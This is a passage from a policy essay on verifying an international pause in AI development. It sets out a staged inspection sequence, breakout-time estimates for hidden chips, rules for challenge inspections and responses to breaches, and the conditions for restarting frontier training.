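Companies could prepare in the meantime by publishing how they use their computing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular disclosures checked by independent auditors. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing on making AI more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. The government would then cap the share for capabilities research. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year, and they propose using that time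 to set up a more durable agreement. Even if this rough estimate is wrong, the audited records would give later inspectors a baseline.

### An illustrative sequence

The sequence below combines the three approaches. It is an illustration, not a published proposal, and its dates and numerical tests are assumptions. It starts with a crude halt because large sites are easy to check, then stops the chip stock from growing, and then restricts activities that are harder to detect. Each restriction stays in force when the next begins, unless the parties lift it under the rules that follow.

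| Stage | Activity stopped | Method | Test before the next stage | Ambiguous finding | Failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First three months | All training at sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents; they may still serve customers | Resident inspectors, job and billing records, satellites | Inspectors enter every declared site; analysts find 59 out of 59 such sites in a blind trial | Owner opens its records within 24 hours or switches off the chips in question | Chips that inspectors cannot cover go off; analysts repeat the trial within three months |
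| 2. Rest of the first year | Production of training-capable chips | Inspectors in chip and packaging plants, sales records, a search for old chips | No more than about 160,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for in either country | Auditors trace missing chips from buyer to buyer, then request inspections | Production stays off and the search continues |
| 3. Second year | Post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP; AI systems doing research on better AI | Inspectors inside laboratories, code review, whistleblowers | Inspectors find all the forbidden projects that a separate team has planted; no more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for | Interviews, then a code review by a neutral team | A cap on all computing for capabilities research replaces the detailed rules |
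| 4. Third year onwards | Training above a much lower limit, at sites of any size | Register of small clusters, limits on links, power sensors | Yearly recount; no further stage | Inspectors visit all suspected sites in a network on the same day | Tighter limits on research while the search for chips resumes |

Finding 59 sites without a miss would be good evidence that undisguised sites can be detected but little evidence that disguised ones can, so the parties also need an accurate chip count.

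### How accurate the chip count must be

*AI breakout time* proposes borrowing a measure from nuclear arms control. Breakout time is how long a violator would need to reach the forbidden result after it starts cheating. Like the catch-up time in Gan's model, it should be longer than detection and response together. For hidden chips divided among $n$ sites of equal size, the rule for distributed training gives

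$$t_b = \frac{L \times n^{0.195}}{U \times P \times u}$$

Here $t_b$ is the breakout time, $L$ the computation needed for a forbidden model, and $U$ the number of unaccounted-for H100-equivalents. $P$ and $u$ are the speed and utilisation of each chip, as before.

Suppose that $L$ is $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, utilisation is 40 per cent, and each hidden site has 10,000 chips. If detection takes three months and a response takes two, breakout must take at least five months. A million missing chips would finish the run in about five weeks. With 160,000 missing chips, it would take just over five months, which is why the illustration uses that number.

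This is less than 1 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so the count has to be far more accurate than today's. MIRI's draft estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Uncertainty about smuggling alone could therefore keep the parties in the second stage for more than a year.

The standard also becomes stricter as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the allowance would fall from 160,000 missing chips to about 40,000 after one year and 10,000 after two. Slower research would give monitors more time to find missing chips.

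Breakout time also depends on when a suspension starts. *AI breakout time* argues that existing models speed up work on their successors, so progress toward a dangerous capability will accelerate. Halting earlier would therefore leave more time to respond to a violation.

### Holding, advancing and reversing

The parties need to decide in advance what happens when a test fails. If the monitoring equipment doesn't work, the crude restriction should remain until it does. If a state blocks the test, the other side should treat that as a breach. Each test also needs a deadline. Otherwise a government could delay the next stage by asking for one more trial, much as opponents of a full nuclear test ban kept raising new doubts about detection.

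Sometimes the danger is serious enough that the parties should add a restriction before they can reliably verify it. *The Closing Window* (2026) would allow inference on existing models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers created a model that was, monitors would have to check inference too, either by looking for forbidden work or by confirming that chips run only approved models. They would also have to monitor small clusters that could run the dangerous model. Waiting until these checks were reliable would make little sense, and the parties might have to switch off many chips.

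MIRI's rules on challenge inspections are too weak to resolve ambiguous findings in a dispute between the two main parties. A host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had approved the visit by consensus. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own intelligence services, but they couldn't compel the other to give them access to a site. Letting each government order some inspections without the other's consent would solve this problem.

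The draft also allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The search for large sites in the earlier example produced 50 false alarms, which would take two and a half years to check at that rate. Inspectors should therefore save these visits for cases where two unrelated kinds of evidence agree, such as satellite images and an informant's report. If the only evidence is an unexplained power reading, they should ask for records first.

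A proven breach needs a proportionate response. If a company carried out a small training run, the host government could confiscate the chips and prosecute those responsible. If a government had secretly trained a frontier model, the other side might resume an equivalent amount of training under inspection while the two negotiated. That would weaken the suspension but reduce the violator's gain. MIRI's draft allows limited military action as a last resort, which would be extremely dangerous between nuclear powers.

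In Gan's model, a stage becomes harder to hold over the years because compute growth makes secret training more tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation worthwhile for almost 32 months, only about half of Plan A's five-year pause. Doubling the cost makes cooperation unworkable from the start. The numbers are illustrative, but they support stopping the growth of the chip stock early and funding research to make inspection cheaper as well as more accurate.

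### Lifting restrictions

Better verification can justify loosening a crude rule before the danger has passed. In the illustration, large sites stop all training at first because inspectors cannot reliably tell small permitted runs from large forbidden ones. Once inspectors can tell the difference, the small runs could resume.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives three possible tests for monitoring sites that are supposed to run only inference. Passing any one of them would make its author confident that monitoring slows training substantially. Monitors could account for more than 95 per cent of the computation. They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a forbidden run keeps losing its progress. Or they could repeat enough of the work to reduce the capacity for hiding data in the site's output to below 0.01 per cent. The author knew of no prototype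 that passed any of these tests. In the best case, power meters combined with re-execution leave 5.9 per cent of the computation unaccounted for, so they fall just short of the first test.

Lifting the ban on frontier training, by contrast, depends on whether the models would be safe. In MIRI's path, the world first has to solve problems such as controlling superintelligence, preventing misuse and avoiding a concentration of power. MIRI says this list of problems may change as people learn more, and the path includes no measurable test for whether they have been solved. Review conferences would meet every three years, but amending the agreement would require a consensus of the Executive Council. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the main prohibitions in force indefinitely.

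The restart could be dangerous if chips had accumulated during the pause. If the stock doubled each year for two years, developers could complete a four-month run in one month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines this in a model of a single AI laboratory, where a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk during the wait but avoids 0.201 afterwards, because the laboratory has more computing power and spends less time holding each dangerous model.

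Pausing later produces a worse result. A pause that starts at month 12.8 adds as much risk as it removes, and one that starts later raises the total risk. The model is also based on the assumption that the risk from each advance increases only in proportion to the speed of progress. If faster progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up after the pause could cancel the benefit. These are reasons to pause early and limit the speed of the restart.

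The hardwired pause would make a sudden restart harder, because states would have retired many of the old training chips and factories would have to resume making them. The proposal also includes internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. These would be a sensible place to resume larger runs, since inspectors could watch the runs from the first day.

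In the illustrative sequence, the parties would raise the training limit in steps, each time after independent evaluators had tested models from the previous step. Both sides would resume on the same date, and monitoring would continue after the ban ended. The steps should be smaller than seems necessary, because training also becomes more efficient. If the limit tripled each year and training became three times more efficient, effective training could increase ninefold each year. If a model failed its evaluation, its developer would have to keep it under guard, and the limit would return to the previous level.

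A government may also want to leave before the others agree to lift any restrictions. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A state leaving in order to race would probably not do this voluntarily. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. MIRI therefore mentions stronger options, such as switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Both need secure hardware, so an early suspension could not use them.
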